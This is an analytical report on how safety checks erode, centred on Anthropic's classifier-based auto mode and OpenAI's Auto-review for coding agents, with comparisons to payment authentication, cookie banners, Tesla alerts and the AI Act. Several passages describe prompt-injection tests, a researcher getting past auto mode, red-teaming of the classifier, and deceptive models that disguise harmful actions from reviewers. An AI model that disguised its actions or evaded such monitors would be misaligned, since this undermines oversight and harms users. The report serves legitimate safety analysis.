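The testers had little reason to look, because they weren't working in their own code and would have lost nothing in an accident. The loss L in the earlier formula was therefore close to zero. They also didn't know that anyone was measuring their response to danger. The students in the Android experiment, who knew exactly which permissions to refuse, still caught 55% of risky apps after three weeks.

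Programmers probably catch more than 13.6% on their own projects, just as people heeded browser warnings more often on their own computers than in the laboratory. But their catch rate would have to be more than six times as high to match the classifier's, and tripling it would raise it to only 41%.

The experiment compares the classifier with people who click through prompts, so it can't show that the classifier would do better than a person who reads each command knowing it could affect a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

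The published account also omits the false-alarm rate for the version of the classifier in the experiment, which matters because a classifier can always catch more by blocking more. It doesn't give the number of different commands either. If the testers together saw only a handful of different commands, the 89% reflects how the classifier handled those few, and the figure might be quite different for others.

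Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. In May and June 2026 it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% involved harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%.

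Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users may have been more experienced or may have used it for safer tasks. They may also have run longer sessions, with more opportunities for harm, which would make their lower rate more impressive. The rate is a percentage of flagged sessions, so it would fall without any reduction in harm if auto mode sessions were more likely to be flagged for harmless reasons. For example, ten harmful sessions would be 6.3% of 160 flagged sessions but 2.4% of 420. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions in either group.

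### The change of default

Auto mode began as a research preview on Anthropic's Team plan. It reached the Pro plan in the week of May 18, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In early June, Anthropic (2026) offered it as an option to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. Enterprise customers and people who pay by use were to follow after their administrators had time to review the change. According to a September 28 entry in Claude Code's change log (Anthropic, 2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan and with every provider for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Administrators can turn it off, and organizations with Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start with approval prompts.

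On September 29, Anthropic made auto mode the default for some unattended runs, in which nobody is present to answer a prompt. It reversed the change on October 16, and these runs now block any action that would need approval unless the user chooses otherwise.

On October 22, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default in their organizations.

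The change applied automatically to people who had left the original setting alone. Anyone who had already chosen a default mode kept it, including bypass mode, although Claude Code may ask them once if they want to switch. The change added a check for people with broad standing permissions but removed one for people who read their prompts carefully, unless they switched back to manual approval or wrote rules to keep prompts for particular commands.

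Anthropic also added the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to the prompts shown to users who still approve shell commands by hand. Like "don't ask again", this option appears when a prompt has just interrupted the user, but it is safer to choose.

Some customers combine the classifier's approvals with their own review. For *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, goes back to checking each action when he works on live infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews anything that Claude sends to his colleagues. Before auto mode came out, he had been building his own version, which approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. It would therefore have left more decisions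 to people than Anthropic's design does.

Gusto found that the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure doesn't measure how often the classifier was right. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so these satisfied customers aren't a fair sample.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its own classifier, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex already runs in a sandbox that limits it to certain files and cuts off the internet. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, actions the sandbox permits run without review. When Codex needs to go beyond those limits, a second Codex agent decides whether it may.

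| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands and other actions that no rule or exemption covers | Actions that need to leave the sandbox |
| What it reads | User's messages and agent's actions, without tool output | User's messages, agent's visible messages, actions and relevant tool output |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
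| How a user overrides a block | Names the specific action, though some blocks remain | Approves one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |

The two companies made opposite choices about whether the reviewer sees tool output. OpenAI's reviewer does, so it has more information, and it can also look things up, though it rarely does. For a command like Grigorev's, it might check which systems the command would destroy. But the tool output it reads may include text written by an attacker.

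The main advantage of OpenAI's design is that the operating system enforces the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. In the snapshot of internal use from Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 actions that needed review and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so users were interrupted 3 times instead of 720. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which people can combine with auto mode, but Anthropic considers the sandbox high-maintenance because each new capability needs setting up.

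In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. Since users approve nearly everything, this mostly shows that the reviewer seldom blocks actions. On synthetic cases, it caught 90.3% of overreaching actions. That rate isn't comparable with the 83% implied by Anthropic's March figures, because Anthropic's 52 cases were real.

OpenAI, like Cursor, has withdrawn a stricter alternative. Codex's "untrusted" approval policy required approval for every command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. OpenAI retired it on August 20 (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*). Two weeks earlier, the company had added a startup option, `--approve-for-me`, that hands approvals to Auto-review (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). Claude Code still has a manual mode.

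The only direct comparison is an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Nearly all of that difference comes from the models rather than the classifiers. With no classifier, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented more than two-thirds of the successful attacks, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

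### Objections

When auto mode came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by protections against prompt injection that rely on AI, because they are "non-deterministic by nature". A sandbox blocks the same thing every time, but a classifier may allow an action it blocked a moment ago. He wanted agents to run in a sandbox by default.

People are not deterministic either, and the 1,053 testers were much less reliable than the classifier. That is a reason to replace the person, but not to go without a sandbox. Millions of users also share the same classifier, so an attacker who finds a way past it can try it on all of them, while one person's inattention is harder to exploit at scale. OpenAI largely accepts Willison's point. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems like theirs ever to provide deterministic guarantees, and the company tells users in its documentation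 to correct the sandbox's limits if too many ordinary actions need review.

Willison's example was a command that installs the software packages a project lists. Auto mode allows this command by default, and the command looks the same even if an attacker has tampered with one of the packages. A human reviewer would almost certainly approve it too, but a sandbox could limit the damage.

Tests against a fixed set of attacks can also give too much confidence. In the summer of 2026 Cat Wu of Anthropic said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that on August 26 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting past auto mode in three or four out of five runs, depending on the setup. Crosley points out that this is compatible with the result of zero in 720, because Rehberger's attack wasn't in that set. Five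 runs are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, but one working attack shows that the true rate for all attacks wasn't zero. Anthropic had also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its overall miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Like an AI code reviewer, the classifier may share the agent's blind spots, since both are usually Claude models. Hiding the agent's explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier, but doesn't help if both misunderstand a request in the same way. The testers' results suggest that people and models make some of the same errors, so a classifier from another company might not remove the problem.

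The companies differ somewhat on how well a classifier protects against a deceptive agent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic is a little more hopeful, arguing that a classifier that looks only at actions can catch a model with concealed motives if the model's actions break a rule. These views can both be right, because some harmful actions break no rule. For those, both companies point to monitoring the model's reasoning as a separate safeguard.

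Outsiders have had trouble checking the current version. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October comparison of approval systems, included auto mode but ran its classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of a Claude model, so its results don't apply to the product Anthropic ships. Ji and colleagues tested Anthropic's actual product, but in April, four months before it became the default.

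## Checks that law or liability holds in place

A European bank must satisfy a regulation before it can skip a confirmation on an online payment, and Tesla had to add warnings to its cars after a US regulator investigated crashes. Anthropic and OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission to replace approval prompts with a classifier.

An outside rule can forbid a company from removing a check, or it can make the company pay for the harm the check would have prevented. Suppose a shop sells 100,000 items a year online at €80 each, and a security step at checkout drives away 2% of buyers. At a profit margin of 20%, the step costs the shop €32,000 a year. If the step prevents €50,000 of fraud a year, it is worth having overall, but a shop that doesn't pay for the fraud will still want to drop it. If the shop has to cover the fraud, dropping the step leaves it €18,000 a year worse off.

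### Two factors and a limit on fraud

The EU payments directive, PSD2, requires "strong customer authentication" for most online payments. The customer has to give at least two of three kinds of proof: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. Typically the bank's app shows her the amount and the shop's name, and she approves with a fingerprint on a phone registered with the bank. The approval works only for that amount and that shop, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it for a different payment.

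Shops feared that customers would abandon their purchases. A major criticism of the first draft of the detailed rules was that it would force up to 70% of online transactions through the extra step, according to the payments consultancy Consult Hyperion (2017). The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the rules, responded in February 2017 with an exemption for providers that have little fraud. In 2019 a study for the payments company Stripe, which sold software for handling the new step, predicted that the requirement would cost European businesses €57 billion in its first year. Regulators put off enforcement for online card payments from September 2019 to the end of 2020 but kept the requirement.

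Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2023) lets a provider skip authentication for a payment that its monitoring rates as low-risk, as long as its overall fraud rate for that type of payment stays within a limit. The limit is stricter for larger payments.

| Largest payment that can skip the step | Fraud limit for online card payments | Fraud limit for online credit transfers |
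|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates its fraud rate over 90 days by dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments of that type, including authenticated ones.

Suppose a provider handles €200 million of online card payments in a quarter, €100,000 of it fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can skip the step for low-risk payments of up to €250. A €300 payment needs the step however safe it looks, unless another exemption applies. If fraud rises to €140,000 on the same volume, the rate is 0.07%, and the provider must report this to its regulator. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, it must stop using the exemption for payments over €100. It can't resume until it has spent a full quarter within the limit.

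Microsoft could exempt parts of Windows from UAC without publishing how often malware exploited the exemptions. A payment provider that wants to interrupt its customers less, by contrast, has to keep measuring its fraud rate and bring the check back if the rate rises above a limit. Because the rate is an average, a provider with many safe customers can stay under the limit while a small group of its shops suffers a lot of fraud. Setting a similar limit for AI agents would require a reliable count of their accidents, and nobody has one.

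PSD2 also makes banks pay for much of the fraud. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. In other cases of unauthorized payment, the bank usually has to refund her before disputing her liability. *Payment services* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) describes a dispute in which a customer of a Polish bank typed her login details into a fake banking site and lost about €700. The bank refused a refund because it said she had been grossly negligent. The court ruled in October 2026 that the bank had to pay by the end of the next business day. It could then try to recover the money from her, but would have to prove the negligence.

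By Herley's reasoning, a customer who expects a refund has less reason to read the prompt. But the bank, unlike the customer, can redesign the prompt or improve its fraud detection, so it makes sense to give the bank most of the incentive to prevent fraud.

### What happened to payment fraud

The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, put fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. That was about 0.002% of the value of all transactions, which the two authorities call stable. That percentage implies about €210 trillion in payments, most of which must have been large transfers between businesses, so it isn't comparable with the limits in the table. It is also rounded so heavily that a 20% rise might not show.

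The authorities concluded that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, especially with cards. A&O Shearman, a law firm, puts card fraud at €1.3 billion in 2024, up only 4%. The firm suggests that criminals may be exploiting the exemptions, since fraudulent card payments outnumber other fraudulent payments, but this is weak evidence because people make so many card payments. In the authorities' 2024 report, card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply. This is better evidence that authentication reduces fraud, though cross-border payments differ in other ways too, so authentication probably explains only part of the gap.

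Fraud in which the criminal manipulates the payer is growing. Google's one-day wait on Android is meant to interrupt phone scams of this kind. Two-factor authentication proves who the customer is but not that she has understood the situation.

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that on October 29, 2026, the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, adopted its position on both by 27 votes to none. Neither is law yet because the European Parliament still has to vote, but the chair of the responsible committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unchanged. Under the deal negotiators reached in November 2025, providers would also have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their provider. Banks would then have more reason to stop payments that customers themselves have approved.

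### Cookie banners

With cookie banners, the law requires consent but mostly leaves the design of the question to companies that want the answer to be yes.

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on visitors' devices, often to track them across sites. Since 2009, EU law has required consent for cookies that a site doesn't strictly need, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made the standard for consent stricter in 2018. Sites could avoid asking by using only necessary cookies, but most commercial sites chose to track visitors and show consent banners, which visitors have complained about ever since.

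There is little evidence that the banners inform anyone, but good evidence that their design affects what visitors choose. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues showed different notices to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website and found that the notice's position and any preselected options had a large effect on what people did. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues examined consent pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met a minimal reading of the law. In an experiment with 40 people, they also found that removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Choices that depend this much on the placement of one button are a poor guide to what people want. The banners do protect visitors who take the trouble to refuse, at least on sites that honor the refusal.

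In November 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing the banners as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a way to cut businesses' compliance costs. Article 88b would have let people set their preference once, in the browser, and required websites to respect it. Like the model in Chrome that silences notification requests, this would have spared people the question without giving sites the permission they requested.

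The Council removed that article from its draft on June 18, 2026, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026). Dachwitz (2026) attributes the decision to intensive lobbying and identifies Germany and Google as the banners' defenders in his headline, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*. Users' dislike of a prompt usually helps get it removed, but here companies that profit from tracking had reason to prefer a banner, through which many people accept tracking, to a browser setting that many would use to refuse it. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reported that nineteen digital rights groups asked lawmakers in September to adopt the Commission's proposal.

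The Council agreed its final position on October 21. Websites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, compared with six in the Commission's proposal. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) adds that sites would no longer need consent for cookies that measure contextual advertising or limit how often a person sees an advertisement. Someone who visits a site weekly and always refuses could face 52 requests a year if the site keeps asking. The new rule would reduce that to about three, but it would not prevent the first request from each new site.

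None of this is law yet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions then have to negotiate. (The web page for the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), which announced the October position, has a cookie banner.)

### Tesla's attention alerts

Tesla's Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The car checks this by sensing slight pressure on the steering wheel and, in newer models, by using a cabin camera. Its alerts work like a safety confirmation that the driver has to keep renewing, and if she doesn't respond to them, Autopilot eventually switches off.

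Many owners call the alerts about holding the wheel nagging. Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, describes a Twitter exchange about Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system. A user argued that anyone who had driven 10,000 miles with FSD shouldn't have to get these alerts. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed and said an update was coming. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began asking questions.

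NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 with an inquiry into 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes and found 467 relevant. In 211 of these, the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that the system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot let the car do, and that foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The summary doesn't compare these crashes with the number that happen without Autopilot, so it doesn't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall.

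Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023 and sent a software update to 2,031,220 cars, although it stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The update made the alerts more prominent and added checks when the driver turned Autopilot on or used it off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings would lose Autopilot for a week.

According to Quartz, owners complained to the regulator that the new warnings were excessive and that ordinary actions such as checking a side mirror could trigger them. One wrote, "Ultimately, I think it makes the Autopilot feature useless." A warning for checking a mirror would be a bad false alarm because it would discourage something careful drivers do. But other complaints may have come from people who had grown used to reading their phones while driving.

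Tesla couldn't respond by simply withdrawing the update, as Microsoft had withdrawn its macro block, but the recall left it some freedom. In a letter of May 2024, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency listed its doubts:

- It knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update.
- When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.
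- Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of one of the new checks. (The letter doesn't give the direction.)
- A simpler way of turning Autopilot on, which was supposed to reduce confusion, was off by default in recalled cars, and a driver could change the setting while driving.

The 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed, because NHTSA had not yet worked out how many there would have been without it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counted 2,007,492 updated cars by January 2026, almost 99% of the total, but this doesn't show whether their drivers paid more attention.

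### Looser, then tighter, then looser

The recall concerned Autopilot, but much of the later argument has been about FSD. In 2024 Tesla began relying mainly on the cabin camera to monitor FSD drivers, so most of them were no longer asked to nudge the wheel. This may have been an improvement, since a driver can keep a hand on the wheel without looking at the road, but it made the check depend on the camera's view of the driver's eyes.

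In December 2025 a user asked Musk whether the latest version of FSD allowed texting at the wheel. "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," he replied, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reported that safety experts called the practice illegal. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.3 driver monitoring* says that Tesla had reportedly scaled back driver monitoring in releases before June 2026. In the release notes for the June version, Tesla promised more sensitive monitoring and better tracking of the driver's gaze.

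Some Teslas had also started to recommend FSD to tired drivers. One message, which Capitol Releases quotes from WIRED's reporting, read "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". NHTSA told Tesla it was concerned because FSD requires an attentive driver, and the message encouraged drivers to use it when they might not be able to supervise it. The car had detected the danger correctly, but the message could make the driver rely on the software even more.

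Owners have got around the camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves propped in front of the lens, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). In August 2026, *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) described a driver who played video games all the way to his destination and boasted that he had beaten the eye tracking. NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the videos in a letter asking whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards. In late November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) still described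 dozens of dangerous cases in the United States and Canada.

Videos of drivers asleep while using FSD prove that the monitoring can fail while it is switched on. People post these videos for attention, so they can't show how often this happens, and drivers fall asleep in ordinary cars too. One owner who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system improved. Uber's test operator had also stopped watching a system that seldom failed.

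In the Netherlands, drivers have to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can turn on Tesla's Full Self-Driving. That ensures they have seen the rules once, but not that they stay awake at the wheel a year later. US regulators can demand a recall if they find a defect, but no federal safety standard specifies how quickly a car must detect that its driver is asleep. Tesla therefore had to have alerts after the recall, but nobody had set what share of lapses the alerts had to catch.

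### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that sort job applications, assess people's credit or help run power grids. An ordinary coding agent is not among them, so the act doesn't stop a vendor from removing the agent's approval prompts.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Depending on the system, its overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A separate article requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the right competence, training and authority.

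Awareness is a modest goal, since the students in the Android experiment had passed a quiz on which permissions to reject, and many still accepted them three weeks later. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them. He argued that the policies can do harm, because a human's presence makes a flawed system look acceptable. Article 14 is somewhat better than the policies he criticized, since it requires effective oversight and makes the designer partly responsible for it. But it doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch.

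The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person is who she claims to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face. EU or national law can also waive the requirement for a second person, if it considers it disproportionate, in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

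A second confirmation may add little if it relies on the same misleading resemblance as the first. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after facial recognition software matched his driver's license photo to a blurry video image of a shoplifter. A security contractor seemed to confirm the match by picking him out of a set of photographs, but she had only watched the same video and had never seen the thief in person. Williams was innocent. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police can no longer arrest someone on the basis of a facial recognition match followed directly by a photo lineup, and must have independent evidence.

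These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The postponement took effect in July 2026, as Cornelißen notes. Article 14 now applies from December 2, 2027, to the listed uses, including biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Many systems already in use by those dates will be exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

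Once the duties apply, an inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, that its instructions mention automation bias and that the log holds two names for each match. A company could pass on all three while its reviewers approve everything. The law would then keep the check in place without making it work, as it has with cookie banners. Of the four rules, only the payment exemption depends on a continuing measurement of harm, and a provider can stay under its limit while some of its customers approve payments to criminals.

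## What predicts whether a check survives

European payment authentication has a regulator monitoring the harm it is meant to prevent, but few other checks do. Some checks without one have lasted for decades, while others were removed within weeks.

The table compares fourteen checks. A check was "right" if it concerned a real danger, and "harm" means what happens when a dangerous action goes ahead.

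| Check | How often it fired | How often it was right | Who bore the friction | Who bore the harm | Bypass | Outside rule | Catch rate measured | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 double entry | Every treatment | Unknown | Operators | Patients | Return key | None at first | No | AECL hollowed it out before the first installation |
| Windows UAC | Half of sessions, later a third | Unknown | Users, developers | Users | Off switch | None | None published | Microsoft weakened the default in 2009 |
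| Office macro block | Internet files with macros | Unknown | Firms using macros | Recipients, employers | Several steps | None | No | Microsoft withdrew it, then restored it |
| Malware and phishing warnings | Listed sites only | Nearly always | Users | Users | Click-through | None | Roughly, 77–93% in 2013 | Browsers kept them |
| Certificate warnings | Certificate errors | Probably seldom | Users, site owners | Users | A link, unless the site forbids it | None | No | Google strengthened them |
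| Chrome's HTTP warning | Less than weekly for most | Attacks probably rare | Users, site owners | Users | Off switch | None | No | On by default since October 2026 |
| Second person in the cockpit | When a pilot left | Almost never | Crews, airlines | Everyone on board | Airline's own assessment | Advice only | No | German airlines dropped it; EASA later revived it |
| Uber's second operator | Every test drive | Unknown | Uber | Other road users | None known | None | No | Uber removed it, then restored it after a death |
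| Nuclear two-person rule | All handling and launches | Unknown | Military crews | The public | None for launch crews | Defense Department rule | None published | In force since about 1960 |
| EU payment authentication | Most online payments | Seldom | Customers, shops | Mostly banks | Exemptions tied to fraud | EU law | Fraud rate only | Regulators kept it |
| Cookie banners | Most new sites | Unclear | Visitors | Visitors | Designs that favor "yes" | EU law | No | Still on screen, with little effect |
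| Tesla's attention alerts | Repeatedly on a drive | Unknown | Drivers | Drivers, other road users | Sunglasses, photographs | Recall | No | Tesla has both tightened and loosened them |
| Claude Code's prompts | Up to hundreds a session | Unknown; users refused 3% | Users | Users, employers, customers | Bypass mode, standing permissions | None | 13.6% in one staged test | Anthropic made a classifier the default |
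| Android's one-day wait | Once per user | Unknown | Enthusiasts | Scam victims | Installing from a computer | None | No | Google has kept it so far |

The accuracy and catch rate columns have the most gaps. For most of these checks, nobody has published how many dangers they stopped, so outsiders can't tell how much protection a company gave up when it weakened one.

### A check can outlive its protection

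The last column needs careful reading, because a check can stay on screen after it has stopped protecting anyone. The Therac-25 still displayed "verified" when the operator had only copied the values. Cookie banners have spread across the web but do little for visitors who click whatever closes them.

Developers can also remove a prompt and keep users protected. Chrome's engineers eliminated many certificate warnings by fixing their causes, without making users less safe. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cuts Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The sandbox still limits the damage those actions can do if it is configured correctly.

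Claude Code's new default is a loss on screen, but for people who approved everything by reflex it is probably a gain in protection.

Approval logs are poor evidence of trust. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they sometimes skipped review under time pressure, so repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead. A vendor that used past approvals to decide which prompts to drop could easily mistake fatigue for a wish to see fewer prompts.

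### Six candidate predictors

Checks are more likely to survive if they are rare and accurate, and browser warnings fit this pattern best. Malware warnings are nearly always right, and most Chrome users rarely see the HTTP warning. Both remain in place. Claude Code's prompts, which were frequent and mostly about safe actions, are no longer the default.

How rarely a check appears seems to matter most when the vendor is free to give in to complaints. Payment authentication interrupts millions of legitimate purchases and has survived, as have cookie banners. Apple's screen-recording reminder appeared only once a week for each program, and users still got Apple to cut it to once a month.

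How often a check asks for confirmation also affects how well it protects. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards for the same coding agent, one that asks a person five times and another that asks hundreds of times. It argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer is worn out by the time a malicious action arrives. Suppose the first guard flags the dangerous action 80% of the time and a fresh reviewer then stops it 70% of the time. Together they stop it 56% of the time. If the second guard sends everything to a tired reviewer, it stops only what that reviewer catches, which would be 14% at about the rate among Anthropic's testers. Asking about everything would be safer only if the tired reviewer caught more than 56%.

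An attacker can deliberately wear reviewers out with approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks.

A check is more likely to survive when the harm from removing it falls on whoever decides whether to keep it. European banks pay for much of the fraud they fail to stop, and Citigroup tightened its limits after losing $48 million. In contrast, AECL dropped double entry to save operators some typing, when the harm would fall on patients.

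Individuals follow the pattern much less closely. Zhong and colleagues found that some users of coding agents knowingly risked their own files to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. Many pilots opposed the two-person cockpit rule, even though a pilot locked out by a suicidal colleague would die with the passengers.

Scale may explain the difference. A bank sees fraud every day and can add up the losses, while most individuals will never see the accident their check is meant to prevent. The risk of bearing a harm does little to motivate someone who has never experienced it. Browser makers are a different kind of counterexample, since they strengthened their warnings even though their users bore nearly all the harm.

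An **outside mandate** is the best predictor of whether a check survives. Every check in the table backed by a binding rule is still there in some form, including Tesla's alerts, which many owners would have liked removed.

A mandate predicts whether a check will survive much better than whether it will protect anyone, as cookie banners and the NSA's two-person rule show. Mandated payment authentication has protected people better, probably because regulators also monitor the fraud rate and make banks pay for fraud. Some browser checks have become stronger without any mandate.

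A recent, visible accident often leads organizations to restore or add checks, but it is much less clear that it keeps those checks in place. Uber restored its second operator after Elaine Herzberg's death, Amazon required peer review after an outage, and Hawaii adopted its two-person rule after the false alert. The German airlines, however, dropped the two-person cockpit rule about two years after the Germanwings crash.

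NASA is the best-documented case of such a reversal. *System Effects*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces what happened to the agency's safety reforms between the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and that of Columbia in 2003. NASA hired more safety staff, then cut them when its budget shrank. It created a headquarters safety office without the direct authority investigators had asked for, and the safety offices at its centers still got their money from the programs they oversaw. Each safe flight made the cuts look more reasonable. Vaughan cautions against judging the reforms in hindsight, since nobody can count the mistakes they prevented.

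A check is easier to keep when developers fix the cause of the complaints about it, because this reduces complaints without reducing protection. Chrome's work on false alarms is the clearest example. Microsoft did some of this for UAC, but then exempted parts of Windows that it had not fixed. Such fixes can be harder to ship than a weaker default, as the delays to Administrator protection show. They also don't always satisfy users. Some turned off Codex's sandbox to avoid the few prompts that remained.

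**A check is more likely to survive when a team owns it and measures it.** Google's browser engineers spent years testing certificate warnings on real users, so they knew which changes worked and could use the data to defend an unpopular warning. At Uber, a camera recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the footage.

But a team tends to improve whatever it measures. Microsoft counted UAC prompts in detail and reduced their number, but published no catch rate. Anthropic measured a catch rate and used it to argue for replacing the human check. That was a reasonable use of the evidence, but it means measurement predicts better decisions about a check, which may include dropping it.

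### Why checks drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) offered a general explanation for the loss of safeguards. He pictured work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy and workers push it away from unbearable workload, and both pushes tend to move it toward unsafe operation.

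People can make a job less safe without deciding to be reckless. They vary how they do it from day to day, notice which way is quicker, and keep doing it that way. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments had separately made choices about passenger numbers, loading, schedules and docking. Each choice made sense within its department, but none of these people could see how the choices combined.

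He thought systems with several layers of defense were especially prone to this, because breaking one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. The Therac-20 fits his account, since its protective circuits hid the software error that later killed patients at Tyler. Similarly, a programmer who approves every `python` command sees no harm until the agent makes a serious mistake.

Safety campaigns can counter this pressure, but Rasmussen thought they worked only for as long as they continued. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible so that people could learn how close they were to it. He also warned that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", which applies to a vendor that sees complaints but not accidents.

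He reasoned largely from disasters, such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, which weakens his evidence because organizations that drifted without an accident, or never drifted, don't produce court reports. His theory explains how checks can erode, but not how often they do.

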